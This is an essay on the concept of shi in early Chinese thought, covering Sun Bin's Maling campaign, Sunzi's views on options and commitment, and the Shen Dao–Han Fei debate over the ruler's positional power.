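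The chapter argues that people can name anything that has a form and can overcome anything they can name. It doesn't explain why naming a thing makes it beatable, but the thought is probably that a general who has identified the kind of army he faces can work out what would defeat it. An expert who sees the enemy's strength therefore also knows his weakness. Two things with the same quality cannot overcome each other, so the general looks for a difference to use as his unorthodox force, such as rest against fatigue or order against disorder.

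The chapter conflates two ways in which advantage is relative. A rested army has an advantage over a tired one but not over another rested one, though no army gains by being tired. With the five agents, which is better depends on the opponent. Water overcomes fire but is overcome by earth, and Master Sun notes in chapter 6 that none of the five always wins. Zhou observes that Sun Bin's pairs do not seem to fit this circular pattern.

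The *Sima fa*, an early military treatise, warns that weapons that are too long are hard to attack with and that ones that are too short do not reach. It advises using long and short weapons together so that each covers the other. A spearman can keep a swordsman at a distance, but is in trouble once the swordsman gets past the spear's point. The commander should therefore match his weapons to the enemy's.

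Quantity also matters, since a few rested men may not be enough against a large, tired army. The philosopher Mencius used a similar comparison when writing about benevolence. He said that people who try to put out a burning cartload of firewood with one cup of water should not conclude that water cannot overcome fire.

In a story told by Sima Qian, Tian Ji, a general of Qi, often raced teams of horses against the princes for high stakes. His guest Sun Bin noticed that the teams differed little in speed and fell into three classes. He advised Tian Ji to run his worst team against his opponents' best, his best against their middle one, and his middle one against their worst. Tian Ji lost one race, won the other two and collected a thousand pieces of gold.

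Suppose the king's team is slightly faster in each class, but any team beats any other from a lower class. If Tian Ji pairs best with best, middle with middle and worst with worst, he loses all three races. There are six possible pairings, and Sun Bin's is the only one that wins two. The improvement comes entirely from which team meets which, and it depends on knowing the king's order in advance. If the king had chosen his order by lot after Tian Ji had fixed his own, Tian Ji's chance of winning two races would have been one in six.

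### Guest and host

Sun Bin's chapter on guest and host applies similar thinking to place. It rates an invader (the guest) with doubled forces as no more than a match for a defender (the host) with halved ones, yet it rejects the idea that numbers or wealth decide wars. The two claims can be reconciled. If the same 10,000 men are worth much more at home than after a long march, counting soldiers alone gives a poor forecast. The argument shows that numbers and wealth are not enough to decide a war, but it doesn't show that they are irrelevant, since an invader who needs extra men to make up for his position must benefit from having them.

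An invader who can divide the defenders' forces and check their advance avoids much of the guest's disadvantage. If he gets the defenders to hurry after him while his own men wait on chosen ground, the defenders arrive tired, even in their own country. This happens in the best-known story about Sun Bin.

### The Maling campaign

According to Sima Qian, Sun Bin and Pang Juan studied the art of war together. Pang Juan became a general in Wei, grew jealous of the more gifted Sun Bin, and had Sun Bin's feet cut off and his face tattooed as if he were a criminal. An envoy from Qi smuggled Sun Bin out of Wei. He later declined to command the army of Qi, saying that a mutilated convict was unfit for the post, and served as Tian Ji's adviser, travelling in a covered wagon.

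Sun Bin had used a similar plan in his first campaign against Wei, before Maling. Wei was besieging the capital of Zhao, and Tian Ji wanted to march there directly. Sun Bin told him to march on Daliang, Wei's capital, instead, because Wei's best troops were away and only the old and weak remained. He said that a person who wants to stop a fight should not join in the punching, and that if form blocks the fighters and shi restrains them, the fight breaks up by itself. Wei's army abandoned the siege, and Qi defeated it at Guiling as it returned.

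Thirteen years later, Wei and Zhao attacked Han, and Han asked Qi for help. Lewis dates Sun Bin's victory in this war to around 341 BC, while the encyclopaedia entry *Sun Bin* places the campaign in 342. Tian Ji again marched on Daliang. Pang Juan left Han and hurried back, but by then the Qi army had already crossed into Wei. So far the ingredient of Qi's shi was the quan of knowledge, because Qi had picked a target that Wei was bound to defend. But Qi was still the guest, and a hostile army was coming up behind it.

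Sun Bin then explained to Tian Ji that the soldiers of Wei were fierce and looked down on those of Qi, who had a reputation for cowardice. A good fighter, he said, goes along with the enemy's shi and guides it to his own advantage. The verb for "goes along with" is yin, as in the *Huainanzi*'s yinshi, but Sun Bin meant to exploit the enemy's confidence rather than hunger or fatigue. The *Huainanzi* describes the shi of morale as belonging to a brave commander who "makes light of" the enemy, and Sima Qian uses the same verb, qing 輕, for Wei's attitude to Qi. By that definition, the Wei army had plenty of shi, and Sun Bin used it to lead them into a trap.

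Sun Bin also quoted the rule that an army loses half its men on a forced march of fifty li, and its chief general on one of a hundred li. To give Pang Juan a reason to hurry, he had the Qi army make enough hearths for 100,000 cooking fires on its first day in Wei, 50,000 on the next and 30,000 on the third. (The English version on the Chinese Text Project site gives a tenth of each figure, but the Chinese is clear.) Pang Juan followed for three days, saw the number fall by 70 per cent, and was delighted. He thought the Qi soldiers were cowards and concluded that more than half of them had run away. This is the quan of knowledge again, since Sun Bin was hiding his army's real form behind a false one. Pang Juan was trying to weigh the enemy's numbers before fighting, as chapter 4 of the *Art of War* recommends, but he accepted false evidence that fitted what he already believed.

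Pang Juan left his infantry behind and set off with light, picked troops, covering two days' distance each day. He now had fewer men, they were tired, and the infantry could not reach them in time to help. The *Huainanzi* lists weaknesses of this kind under yinshi, although Sun Bin had caused these himself. Pang Juan could have kept his army together, sent scouts ahead or let the Qi army go. Sun Bin's advantage came from knowing that Pang Juan, who despised Qi, would rush after its army instead.

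The next ingredient was the ground. Sun Bin reckoned that the pursuers would reach Maling at dusk, where the road was narrow and had obstacles on both sides. He let the enemy into the defile, unlike the defender in the *Huainanzi*, who uses one to keep an enemy out. Troops strung out along such a road can't form a broad line, so most of them cannot help the men under attack. Sun Bin, the guest, had taken over the host's advantages because his soldiers were waiting in position while Pang Juan's were still marching.

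Sun Bin stripped the bark from a large tree and wrote on the white wood that Pang Juan would die beneath it. He placed archers with 10,000 crossbows along both sides of the road and ordered them to shoot together when a light appeared. Pang Juan arrived after dark, noticed the writing and struck a fire to read it. Before he had finished, the archers shot, and his army fell into confusion. He cut his own throat, complaining that he had made that wretch's reputation. The Qi army then destroyed the rest of his forces and captured the crown prince of Wei.

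The last step depended on drill, the *Huainanzi*'s quan of affairs, because a single nervous shot would have revealed the ambush. It also combined the two halves of Master Sun's crossbow image. The loaded bows were the stored force, and the light, which Pang Juan himself provided, was the signal for release.

### What historians doubt

According to Lorge, historians generally consider the early accounts reliable about who won and about relations between states, but much less so about planning, conversations and the course of the fighting. Historians cannot tell whether such details are tidied or invented. By that standard, Qi's defeat of Wei is fairly secure, but almost everything that makes the story a useful illustration of shi is suspect. Sima Qian wrote about two and a half centuries later. His account includes private talks between Sun Bin and Tian Ji, and it is hard to see who could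 have known that Pang Juan died before he finished reading the inscription.

Some of the numbers are also hard to believe. At five men to a fire, 100,000 fires would be enough for half a million soldiers. If 10,000 crossbowmen lined both sides of the road in single file, a metre apart, each line would be five kilometres long, and most of the men could not have seen a small flame by the tree. Ten ranks deep, they would fit into 500 metres, which is possible, but it would take careful arranging to keep the men at the back from hitting those in front.

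Pang Juan's death is uncertain. In the opening chapter of the Sun Bin treatise from Yinqueshan, Sun Bin captures him at Guiling, thirteen years before his supposed death at Maling. Qi may have released him in between, but Sima Qian mentions neither a capture nor a release. The entry *Sun Bin* treats the message on the tree as folklore. It also says the Qi army pretended to lose a series of skirmishes, which Sima Qian does not mention.

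The inscription seems more like a literary convention than something that happened on a battlefield. Galvany (2015), in *Signs, Clues and Traces*, finds that ancient Chinese writers often gave the ideal commander and the sage the same gift of foresight, and a general who writes his enemy's fate on a tree hours in advance has an extreme form of it. The rule about fifty li comes from chapter 7 of the *Art of War*, and whoever attributed it to Sun Bin knew the military treatises and may have shaped the story of the campaign to fit them. If so, the close match between Maling and the *Huainanzi*'s list is not independent evidence that these ingredients win battles.

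Lorge sees no evidence that Sunzi or any other theorist influenced the course of a campaign. Lewis mentions two hereditary generals who reportedly studied military treatises, and thinks it may be significant that both ended in disaster. One was Xiang Yu, who helped bring down the Qin dynasty and then lost the civil war that followed. The other was Zhao Kuo, whose recklessness led the army of Zhao to destruction at Changping in 260 BC.

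## When fewer choices make an army stronger, and when more do

Master Sun expects an army to grow stronger when its general burns its boats, and a surrounded enemy to grow weaker when given a way out, so having shi can't simply mean having many options. Yet he also praises generals who combine their forces in endless ways and whose plans no spy can discover, which seems to favor having options. Chinese commentators argued over these passages for centuries, and Giles translates many of their remarks in his notes.

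### Courage and cowardice

Chapter 5 contains the sentence 勇怯勢也, "courage and cowardice are shi". Giles translates it very differently, as "concealing courage under a show of timidity presupposes a fund of latent energy". He follows Du Mu, a ninth-century poet, who took the sentence as advice about pretending. Du Mu explains that if a well-placed army does not move, the enemy will think it is afraid. The next lines, about bait and false appearances, support him. But Giles admits that this reading gives a key word a different sense here than in the rest of the chapter.

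Li Quan, another Tang dynasty commentator, read the sentence literally. He wrote that timid men become brave when their army has shi, and brave men become timid when the army loses it. In *Sunzi's《Methods of War》*, the blogger lsusr (2021) translates the sentence as a comparison in which one side's cowardice is the other side's bravery. That agrees with Sun Bin's view of advantage as difference, but the Chinese sentence does not mention two sides. Li Quan's reading adds the least to the text, and it fits the advice, a few lines later, to seek victory from shi and not from individuals.

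Xie Youlin (2022), in *From Xing to Shi*, distinguishes three senses of shi in the treatise: a situation or posture, a force, and a fighting spirit centred on courage. Chapter 5 does not separate them, since the crossbow, the sentence on courage and the rolling stone appear close together. If they were separate ideas, praise for commitment under one sense would not conflict with praise for flexibility under another.

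Even on Li Quan's reading, the sentence does not mention options. Position can make men brave by protecting them, and Giles remarks that less reliable troops on strong ground hold out as long as better troops on exposed ground. The troops on strong ground may still have a good line of retreat. The idea that soldiers fight better without one comes from chapter 11.

### Ground with no way out

Chapter 11 lists nine kinds of ground, and several differ mainly in how easily soldiers can leave. An army in its own country is on "dispersive" ground, because the men are close to their families and may scatter. Du Mu adds that they advance without the courage of desperation and find places of refuge when they retreat. Just across the border, they can still turn back easily. Deep in enemy country, with fortified cities behind them, the men hold together. On "desperate" ground, only fighting at once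 can save them.

This complicates Sun Bin's rule that an invader, the "guest", needs far more men than the defending "host". Chapter 11 uses the same two words, but argues that a guest who advances deep into enemy territory gains a unity that the host cannot overcome. Both claims may be right, because the long march that weakens an invader also makes desertion less attractive. The net effect depends on how well the general keeps his army supplied.

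Master Sun claims that soldiers with nowhere to go will die before they run, and will stay alert and obey without waiting for orders. He considers them ordinary people who do not dislike money or long life, and the Song dynasty commentator Zhang Yu explains that they have no choice. Zhang Yu also quotes the *Wei Liaozi*, another military treatise, on a man who runs through a marketplace with a sword while everybody gets out of his way. Someone who has given up on his life and someone who values it do not meet on equal terms, so this does not show that he alone was brave and all the others cowards. The people in the crowd have more options than he does, and he gets through because they take one of them, stepping aside.

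Master Sun does not explain in detail why an exit weakens an army, but a simple example shows how it could. Suppose a soldier's chance of surviving a battle depends on what he does and on what the rest of the army does:

| | The others fight | The others run |
|---|---|---|
| He fights | 80% | 10% |
| He runs | 90% | 50% |

Running gives him a better chance of surviving in either column. Every other soldier faces the same figures, so they all run, and each has a 50 per cent chance. If a river blocks their retreat, they all have to fight, and each has an 80 per cent chance. Losing an option makes every one of them safer. This is one way to explain Master Sun's paradox that an army placed in deadly peril will survive.

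The benefit depends on how well the army does when everyone fights. If the enemy were so strong that only 30 per cent would survive even if everyone fought, closing the road would cause more deaths than leaving it open. Du Mu quotes the Tang general Li Jing on an army trapped like this, in single file between a ravine and a mountain, with its horses roped together and the enemy in front and behind. The best soldiers and the sharpest weapons would be useless there. The passage reminds Giles of the Athenian army that the Syracusans destroyed as it tried to retreat across Sicily in 413 BC. The commentators mostly illustrate the advice with victories, so their examples cannot show how often it fails.

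Their standard case is Han Xin's defeat of the Zhao army in 204 BC. He drew up 10,000 men with their backs to a river, and the Zhao soldiers laughed at what they thought was a mistake. Afterwards he told his officers that if the men had been free to follow their own judgement, they would have fled. But the victory also depended on 2,000 horsemen he had hidden, who seized the Zhao camp when its defenders came out to chase him. The river kept his men fighting until the Zhao soldiers saw his flags on their camp walls and panicked.

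Removing the exits may not be enough. Master Sun warns against relying on tethered horses and buried chariot wheels, which Giles reads as ways to stop an army from running away. He also tells the invading general to feed and rest his men before putting them in danger. In 224 BC the Qin general Wang Jian, unsure of his troops, stayed behind his walls, shared his meals with them and gave them somewhere to bathe. When he heard that they were competing at long-jumping and weight-throwing, he judged them ready. He followed the retreating Chu army and beat it. His men were eager to fight even though they had a safe camp.

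Other writers put more weight on the soldiers' own wishes. In *Love*, Sawyer and Sawyer translate part of a later tactical manual in which troops prefer death to retreat because their commander has cared for them like sons. The *Book of Lord Shang*, a work on government from the state of Qin, recommends combining willingness with compulsion. In a passage translated by Sawyer (2009) in *Martial Qi in China*, a state is strong when its people want to fight and cannot avoid it, and weak when they do not want to fight and can avoid it. According to the Chinese Text Project's *Method of Warfare*, another chapter of that book, a good king's measures make the same people timid in feuds between towns and brave against invaders. Master Sun's approach requires less goodwill. He points out that the men of Wu and Yue hated one another, but would still help each other like left and right hands if a storm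 caught them in the same boat.

Some early thinkers denied that such men were brave. According to a saying attributed to the statesman Guan Zhong, a man who goes into battle because he cannot disobey has not shown courage. Sawyer concludes that fear and courage become "non-issues" once soldiers are caught up in the surge of Sunzi's shi. His conclusion fits chapter 11 better than chapter 5, where shi produces courage.

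Although chapter 11 never uses the word shi, the vocabulary of these passages suggests that they bear on it. When the general leads his men deep into enemy territory, he releases the trigger (ji), as in the crossbow image. The word for the danger into which he throws them, xian, also describes the steepness of a good fighter's shi. Chapter 5 also says that logs and stones are still when they are an 安 and move when they are wei 危. Giles translates these words as "on level ground" and "on a slope", but they equally mean "safe" and "in danger".

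### The road left open

Chapter 7 advises a general who surrounds an army to leave it an outlet, and not to press a desperate enemy too hard. Du Mu explains that the general wants the enemy to believe there is a road to safety, so that they won't fight with the courage of despair. He doesn't intend to let them escape. "After that, you may crush him," Du Mu adds. The outlet gives the enemy's soldiers back the option of running, and each of them has a reason to take it.

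Chapter 11 advises a general who is surrounded to block any way of retreat himself, and Du Mu notes that this is the same advice seen from the surrounded army's side. In 532 Gao Huan, with 2,000 horsemen and just under 30,000 foot soldiers, faced a much larger army that had surrounded him but left some gaps. He filled the gaps with oxen and donkeys roped together. His men saw that they had to win or die, and they charged so fiercely that they broke the enemy's ranks. In this account, Gao Huan's army was stronger because he had removed an option his opponents gave him.

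The commentators disagree about why blocking one's own exit works. Mei Yaochen thinks it makes the men fight desperately, while Wang Xi thinks it removes the temptation to run. Meng thinks the general is deceiving the enemy by seeming to defend his position when he means to break out. This explanation does not depend on the soldiers' despair.

The warlord Cao Cao (155–220), who wrote the earliest surviving commentary on the *Art of War*, faced such a trap in 198, when two enemy forces caught him in a narrow pass. He said afterwards that he had known he would win because they had forced him to fight in a desperate position. But in the story Giles retells, Cao Cao tunnelled into the mountainside by night, hid troops there, and attacked his pursuers from both sides. If so, his army's victory owed at least as much to his ingenuity as to its desperation.

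### Five notes and two forces

Chapter 5 has the best evidence for linking shi to options. Master Sun says there that a general who uses unorthodox force well is as inexhaustible as heaven and earth. There are only five notes, five colours and five tastes, but nobody could hear, see or taste all their combinations. Likewise, he says, battle has only two shi, the orthodox and the unorthodox, but their variations are endless. Giles translates shi here as "methods of attack", so the term is missing from his English, but it appears in the Chinese text on the Chinese Text Project.

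The large numbers come from combining things in order. Five notes can make 9,765,625 different ten-note melodies, even if every note has the same length. An army that could use either orthodox or unorthodox force at each of ten moments would have 1,024 possible sequences. It could carry out only one of them in a given battle, but the enemy would not know beforehand which one.

Cao Cao defined going straight into battle as orthodox force and appearing in the enemy's rear as unorthodox force. Zhang Yu objected that Cao Cao and others had missed how each turns into the other. If the enemy mistakes an unorthodox move for the orthodox one, the real attack will surprise him, whichever direction it comes from. Giles concludes that a surprise attack becomes orthodox as soon as the enemy perceives it. On this view, a general cannot count his unorthodox moves by looking only at his own army, because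 ten routes to the enemy's rear give him no unorthodox force if the enemy is watching all ten.

Chapter 8 adds that a general who knows the ground well will still fail to profit from it if he cannot vary his plans. The commentator Jia Lin notes that the shortest road is normally the best, but not if an ambush is waiting on it, and that an isolated army is normally a good target, but not if it is about to fight desperately. A general can turn down these apparent advantages only if he has another plan.

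### The army without a form

According to chapter 6, the best disposition has no visible form. Giles thinks Master Sun means showing no sign of one's plans, more than literal invisibility. Such an army still needs strict internal order. In chapter 5, its ranks look confused in battle, but nobody can rout them. Mei Yaochen explains that the general has already fixed the units and agreed on the signals for separating and joining. Soldiers who had to work out their places during the fighting could use fewer formations.

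Water is the model for this adaptability because it avoids high ground and runs to low ground, as an army should avoid strength and strike weakness. Water takes a different course in every valley, but within each valley the ground determines that course. A general who followed this model perfectly would have many plans over a career but only one right move against each enemy. Adapting well is therefore different from having many options at a given moment, although a general who has prepared only one move cannot adapt at all.

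Chapter 6 ends by comparing the army's changes to the seasons, the moon and the changing length of the days. Giles calls the comparison "not very happy" because these change regularly, unlike war. He is right, and an enemy could easily prepare for a general who changed his methods as predictably as the moon.

### Whose options

One way to reconcile these passages is to read them as limiting the soldiers' choices but not the commander's. Chapter 11 gives this reading a good deal of support. The general leads his army as if he were leading one man by the hand, and the men follow because they have no alternative. He changes his camps and routes and, like a shepherd with a flock, keeps his soldiers from knowing where they are going. Cao Cao comments that the troops should not share in a plan at its beginning and may only rejoice in its result.

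A commander can gain options by limiting what his soldiers may do on their own. Chapter 7 recommends drums and flags so that the brave cannot advance alone and the cowardly cannot retreat alone. Du Mu illustrates this with a soldier of Wu Qi's who charged out before a battle and came back with two enemy heads. Wu Qi had him executed for acting without orders. The punishment makes more sense when one looks beyond that day's fighting, because a general whose men attack whenever they like cannot stage a false retreat or keep an ambush hidden.

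This account explains the ground with no escape, the soldiers' ignorance and the endless combinations, which belong to the general. It also explains the outlet in chapter 7, because an open road gives the enemy's soldiers a choice their commander does not want them to have. It explains the ladder in chapter 11 less well, because once the general has kicked the ladder away and burned the boats, he cannot order a retreat either.

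The rebel Huan Xuan is a harder case for this account. In 404 he met a much smaller loyalist fleet on the Yangtze, and kept a light boat tied to his warship so that he could escape. Having an option that his men lacked should have been an advantage, but his men lost the will to fight, and the loyalists routed them with fireships. One could reasonably answer that a commander should keep only the options that help him win, and not the option of abandoning his army, but this requires judging what each option is for, rather than simply counting options.

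### Before and after the trigger

Another possible answer is that a general needs options before he attacks and commitment when he does. Chapter 11 ends with an army that is at first as shy as a maiden, then as fast as a running hare once the enemy gives it an opening. In chapter 7, plans should be as dark as night and the attack like a thunderbolt. Giles compares the falcon of chapter 5 to Nelson's flagship at Trafalgar, which sailed under fire for several minutes without firing back until it was close enough for its guns to do the most damage.

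Timing explains the burned boats better than the division between commander and soldiers does, because the general gives up his own retreat only when he no longer wants it. It also explains Huan Xuan's defeat, since he was still keeping a choice open when his men needed him to commit himself. Leaving a surrounded enemy a way out uses the same principle against him, by keeping him from committing himself when he most needs to.

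The order of events in chapter 11 fits the timing account less well. Soldiers lose the chance to go home as soon as they are deep in enemy country, perhaps weeks before a battle, while their general is still altering his plans. During those weeks the soldiers are committed but the general still has options. Timing also fails to explain why orthodox and unorthodox force keep turning into each other "like moving in a circle". Unlike a rolling stone, which cannot change course after its release, an army can hold part of its strength back. Han Xin's horsemen were still waiting when his men by the river had no choice left. The timing account works better if it applies to each part of an army separately.

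### What the enemy thinks is possible

On the remaining account, the moves that matter are those the enemy believes a general could make. This fits formlessness and the division of the enemy's forces, since what an enemy fears makes him spread his men over ten places. It also fits Zhang Yu's view of the unorthodox and Du Mu's view of feigned cowardice. It fits the outlet left for a surrounded army especially well, because Du Mu only requires the enemy to believe that the road is safe. If an ambush is waiting there, the army has gained hardly any real choice, but its soldiers will still think of escape.

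Du Mu also tells the story of Zhuge Liang, who had to defend a town with too few men. He took down his flags, opened the gates and left a handful of people sweeping the ground. The enemy commander suspected an ambush and withdrew. The story is probably legend, but in it a general with almost no options is safe because his opponent thinks he has more.

Game theory makes the link between options and secrecy more exact. Suppose a general can attack a city or a granary, and the defender can guard only one of them. Taking the city is worth 2 to the attacker, taking the granary is worth 1, and attacking a guarded place gains nothing. If the general always attacks the city, an enemy who learns this will guard it, and he will gain nothing. If he instead chooses at random, attacking the city with probability 1/3 and the granary with probability 2/3, he gains 2/3 on average whichever place the enemy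 guards (1/3 × 2 or 2/3 × 1). No other mixture guarantees him as much. Being able to attack the granary therefore helps him even when he attacks the city, provided no spy discovers his choice.

*A game-theoretic interpretation of Sun Tzu's The Art of War* (1994) credits Master Sun with anticipating such mixed strategies, but not with the full idea of an equilibrium, in which each side's plan is the best reply to the other's. His advice therefore only partly deals with an enemy who reasons about it. For example, an enemy who has read chapter 7 will suspect the outlet and may block it, as Gao Huan did. A besieger who expects that might do better to close the ring from the start, and an enemy who expects a closed ring has no reason to collect oxen to block an outlet.

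Soldiers with no way out fight hardest because they themselves believe they cannot escape, regardless of what the enemy thinks. The Zhao army thought Han Xin's men by the river were ridiculous, but the men still fought desperately. Chapter 11 tells the general to proclaim to soldiers on desperate ground that they cannot save their lives, and the commentator Du You suggests burning the baggage, filling in the wells and destroying the stoves to make this plain. If the account included the beliefs of both armies, it would cover nearly all these passages, though the ground and the numbers would still limit what beliefs could do. Li Jing's soldiers in the ravine could not have formed a line of battle, whatever either side believed.

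## Position against ability: Shen Dao and Han Fei on the ruler's shi

Master Sun advises a general not to demand victory of individual soldiers, but the general himself still has to be very good. Political thinkers of the fourth and third centuries BC asked whether even a ruler needs to be exceptional. They used shi for the advantage a ruler gets from his position. Ishikawa Hideaki, in a study of Han Fei's legal thought, notes that Chinese compounds preserve both uses. Shi suggests the latent force of a situation when joined to a word for ground or form, and power when joined to a word for rank or authority.

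### One ruler and many subjects

Shen Dao worked in the fourth century BC at the Jixia Academy, where the kings of Qi supported scholars. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legalism in Chinese Philosophy*, his book once had forty-two chapters. Seven survive in part, and scholars accept a little over 120 fragments as authentic. Zhou (2019) uses these fragments to reconstruct the problem that Shen Dao wanted to solve.

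A ruler is one person, and Shen Dao says that the many always prevail over the few. He compares a ruler and his ministers to the two ends of a balance: when one rises, the other sinks. A minister can therefore outweigh his lord, as the clans that divided Jin had outweighed theirs.

Shen Dao observes that distant relatives gather round a rich family while brothers leave a poor one, which counts against the hope of Confucius's followers that family feeling would keep ministers loyal. He replies to the Mohists, who wanted the ablest people in charge, that the lord may not be the wisest person in the state, and that even if he were, he would wear himself out trying to look after everybody.

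Shen Dao's own solution starts from tools. Even the sage king Yu could not judge a tiny weight by eye, but anybody can weigh it with a balance. A traveller with a boat can reach distant Yue sitting down. The equivalent in government is fa 法, a word that covers laws, standards and methods. When people draw lots to share out horses, Shen Dao says, the lots are no fairer than a good judge, but whoever gets the worst horse has nobody to resent. He also wants each official to hold a single post, since people become skilled at what they do constantly, and rulers to pay their ministers well, since people work for themselves and not for their lord.

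In one fragment, Shen Dao says that a weak crossbow shoots high because its bolt rides the wind, and that an unworthy man's orders take effect because he has "the assistance of the masses". He does not explain how the masses come to assist the ruler, but a simple example suggests one way. A ruler with 100 guards would lose to 10,000 subjects acting together, but his guards outnumber any one subject a hundred to one. If each subject expects the others to obey, each has good reason to obey too, which makes the expectation correct. The ruler's shi would then depend on what his subjects believe about one another, much as a general's often depends on what the enemy believes about him.

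### The boat and the mountain top

In another fragment, Shen Dao says that a pennyweight thrown into deep water sinks to the mud, while a load of a thousand jun (about seven and a half tonnes) floats in a boat from Wu, and he attributes the difference to shi. The load is no lighter in the boat, but the boat displaces enough water to support it. A flat-bottomed boat covering 25 square metres of water would settle 30 centimetres deeper under the load, displacing an extra seven and a half tonnes of water. A small bronze weight sinks because it can't displace its own weight in water.

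Zhou suggests that a larger comparison lies behind this, with the ruler as the sailor, the government as the boat and the people as the water, though he admits that no surviving fragment sets it out. Xunzi used a similar image, in which the ruler is the boat and the common people are the water that can carry or capsize it. Shen Dao's fragments mention water carrying a boat but not capsizing it.

Han Fei (died 233 BC), a member of the ruling family of the state of Han, repeats the example of the boat in chapter 28 of the *Han Feizi*, the book under his name. He adds the example of a short tree on a mountain above a gorge a thousand ren deep, which he says is high because of its position rather than its own height. The Chinese word for timber, cai 材, also means talent, so the image suggests a man of small ability in a great office. His human example is Jie, by tradition the wicked last king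 of the Xia dynasty, who controlled the world because his shi was heavy and not because he was worthy.

Mencius had used nearly the same image to expose a bad argument. He said that an inch of wood can be taller than a tower if one compares only their tops and ignores where they stand. Zhou points out that Han Fei recommends exactly what Mencius objected to. Of Han Fei's two images, the boat explains more because it has a mechanism, while the tree's height doesn't help it do anything. Han Fei comes closer to a mechanism later in the chapter, when he says that a ruler is secure because the whole world joins its strength to carry him.

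### Whether shi was Shen Dao's own theme

Shen Dao owes his reputation as the theorist of shi largely to Han Fei. Yang Soon-ja, who examined the fragments in 2011, doubts that Shen Dao deserves it. In P. M. Thompson's standard edition, the character for shi appears only twice, far less often than fa. One of the two uses is about vision rather than rulers. Li Zhu, a man with legendary eyesight, could not judge the depth of an object under water because the shi made it hard to see.

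Zhou replies that counting a word does not measure the importance of a concept. He cites fragments about water that never use the word, such as one in which the sea and a mountain compete for water and the sea is sure to win. He also accepts the fragment about the pennyweight and the boat, which Thompson left out. It comes from a seventh-century encyclopaedia, whose later editor reassigned it to Han Fei because chapter 28 is so similar. Another fragment, about a boat carrying a heavy cauldron, is in Thompson's edition but does not contain the word shi.

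Zhou is right about word counts, especially when most of the book is missing. But his alternative needs an independent test for whether a passage is about shi, or any remark about water could count. Xunzi's testimony favours Yang. Xunzi knew Shen Dao's work before most of it disappeared, and he criticised Shen Dao for being blinkered by fa. The thinker he called blinkered by shi was Shen Buhai, a chief minister of Han whose surname is a different Chinese character.

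Ma Teng and Hu Wenqi (2023) take a broader view, in which the ruler's shi is one part of a doctrine of non-interference that also includes law, clearly assigned roles and the ruler's self-restraint. They rely partly on a bamboo manuscript of sayings by a Master Shen, which Zhou sets aside because scholars disagree about whether it is Shen Dao's. Even without the manuscript, the fragments support their view on law and roles. Shen Dao probably held that position matters more than personal worth, but Han Fei seems to have turned that idea into a slogan.

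### Three voices in chapter 40

Chapter 40 of the *Han Feizi*, "Objection to Positional Power", is a debate in which Shen Dao speaks first, a critic attacks him, and a third speaker answers the critic. Scholars still disagree about who the last two speakers are, but the third is usually taken to be Han Fei.

Shen Dao begins with a dragon that rides the clouds and a snake that floats on mist. When the sky clears, they are no better off than earthworms and ants, because they have lost what they were riding. Yao, the model of a sage king, could not have governed three people as a commoner, while Jie, as Son of Heaven, could throw the whole world into disorder. Shen Dao concludes that a ruler can rely on shi and position, and that worth and wisdom do not deserve admiration.

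The critic agrees that the dragon needs clouds to fly, but points out that an earthworm can't ride even thick clouds, so the dragon's talent must matter too. Yao used the ruler's position to bring order, while Jie used the same position to bring chaos. Worthy and unworthy people alike can use shi, and since the unworthy are more common, the critic expects it to do more harm than good. Giving it to a bad man is like giving wings to a tiger, which will fly into town and pick people to eat. Without the ruler's position, Jie would have been executed before he had finished his first crime.

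This argument can be put in numbers. Suppose a throne multiplies the effect of whatever its holder does by a thousand. If one person in ten would do one unit of good in private life and the other nine would each do one unit of harm, the average person does 0.8 units of harm, and the average ruler does 800. Making the throne more powerful makes the expected result worse. The critic therefore thinks that the ruler's worth must be decisive. He compares the state to a carriage and shi to its horses. Wang Liang, a famous driver, could cover a thousand li in a day, while a clumsy servant driving the same team would be laughed at.

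Han Fei's reply starts by dividing shi into two kinds. He calls the first natural shi and says that nobody can arrange it. If Yao is born to the throne, ten Jies cannot cause disorder, and if Jie is born to it, ten Yaos cannot prevent disorder. The second kind, which he wants to discuss, is the shi that people set up. His verb, she 設, in effect returns the term to its oldest sense of something set up.

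Han Fei says that sages and tyrants appear once in a thousand generations. Most rulers are average (zhong 中), worse than the sage Yao but better than the tyrant Jie. They keep order if they hold to the law and occupy their position, and bring disorder if they abandon both. He argues that a state that relies on law and shi will have a thousand generations of order for each one that a tyrant ruins, while a state that waits for a sage will have a thousand generations of disorder for each one of order. He compares waiting for Yao to telling a starving man to hold out a hundred days for good grain and meat.

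Han Fei's best argument reuses the critic's carriage analogy. With a good team posted every fifty li, an average driver can cover a thousand li in a day, which the critic thought only Wang Liang's skill could achieve. The journey would have twenty stages of about 20 kilometres each, at an average speed of roughly 17 kilometres an hour over 24 hours. No single team could keep this up for 400 kilometres, but a fresh team might manage it for the little over an hour that each stage would take.

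Han Fei also tells of a man who sells both a shield that nothing can pierce and a spear that pierces everything. When somebody asks what happens if the spear strikes the shield, he has no answer. The modern Chinese word for contradiction, "spear-shield", comes from this story. Han Fei claims that worth and shi are incompatible in the same way, because shi forbids everything and nobody can forbid the worthy anything. This argument is much weaker than the one about the relay. A worthy ruler can hold a powerful office, as Yao did, and the critic never asked for worthy people to be above all restraint.

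In a 2020 study of the chapter, Yuri Pines argues that the debate over position and worth is also about the weakness of hereditary monarchy. A throne that passes from father to son will usually go to somebody ordinary, which was difficult to say to a king. Pines also argues that Han Fei disliked talk about merit because, if worth entitled people to rule, any minister with a fine reputation would be a rival to the king. *A mediocre ruler must rule* (2025) likewise starts from Han Fei's remark that most rulers have little talent, and finds that his analogies make the ruler look paranoid.

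### Does law answer the critic?

Han Fei shows that a state need not wait for a sage, and he has the better of that argument because a hereditary monarchy cannot produce one on demand. The charge that position amplifies whatever its holder wants is harder for him to answer. He accepts that disorder follows when a tyrant like Jie comes to the throne, and disputes only how often this happens.

Han Fei's thousand generations can't be a literal estimate. Traditional chronology puts Yao about two thousand years, or some eighty generations, before Han Fei, and the chapter names two tyrants from that time, Jie and the last king of Shang, which makes one in forty. Ordinary rulers are still a large majority at that rate, but Han Fei counts generations and ignores how much harm each ruler does. A tyrant with a powerful enough throne might do more harm than many competent kings do good. If one reign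 in forty is a tyranny, the arrangement does more good than harm only if the tyranny is less than thirty-nine times as bad as an ordinary reign is good. At one in a thousand, the limit rises to 999 times.

The law could help if it restricted what a ruler may do. Han Fei wants the ruler to follow it and to keep his likes and dislikes out of government. A ruler who did so would further the law's purposes instead of his own. But Yoshida Kōichi (2012) points out that Han Fei's ruler is also the lawgiver, so he has to restrain his own will. An average king may manage this, particularly if it spares him work, but a tyrant has no reason to try. And if the law has bad purposes, a king who obeys it will carry them out efficiently.

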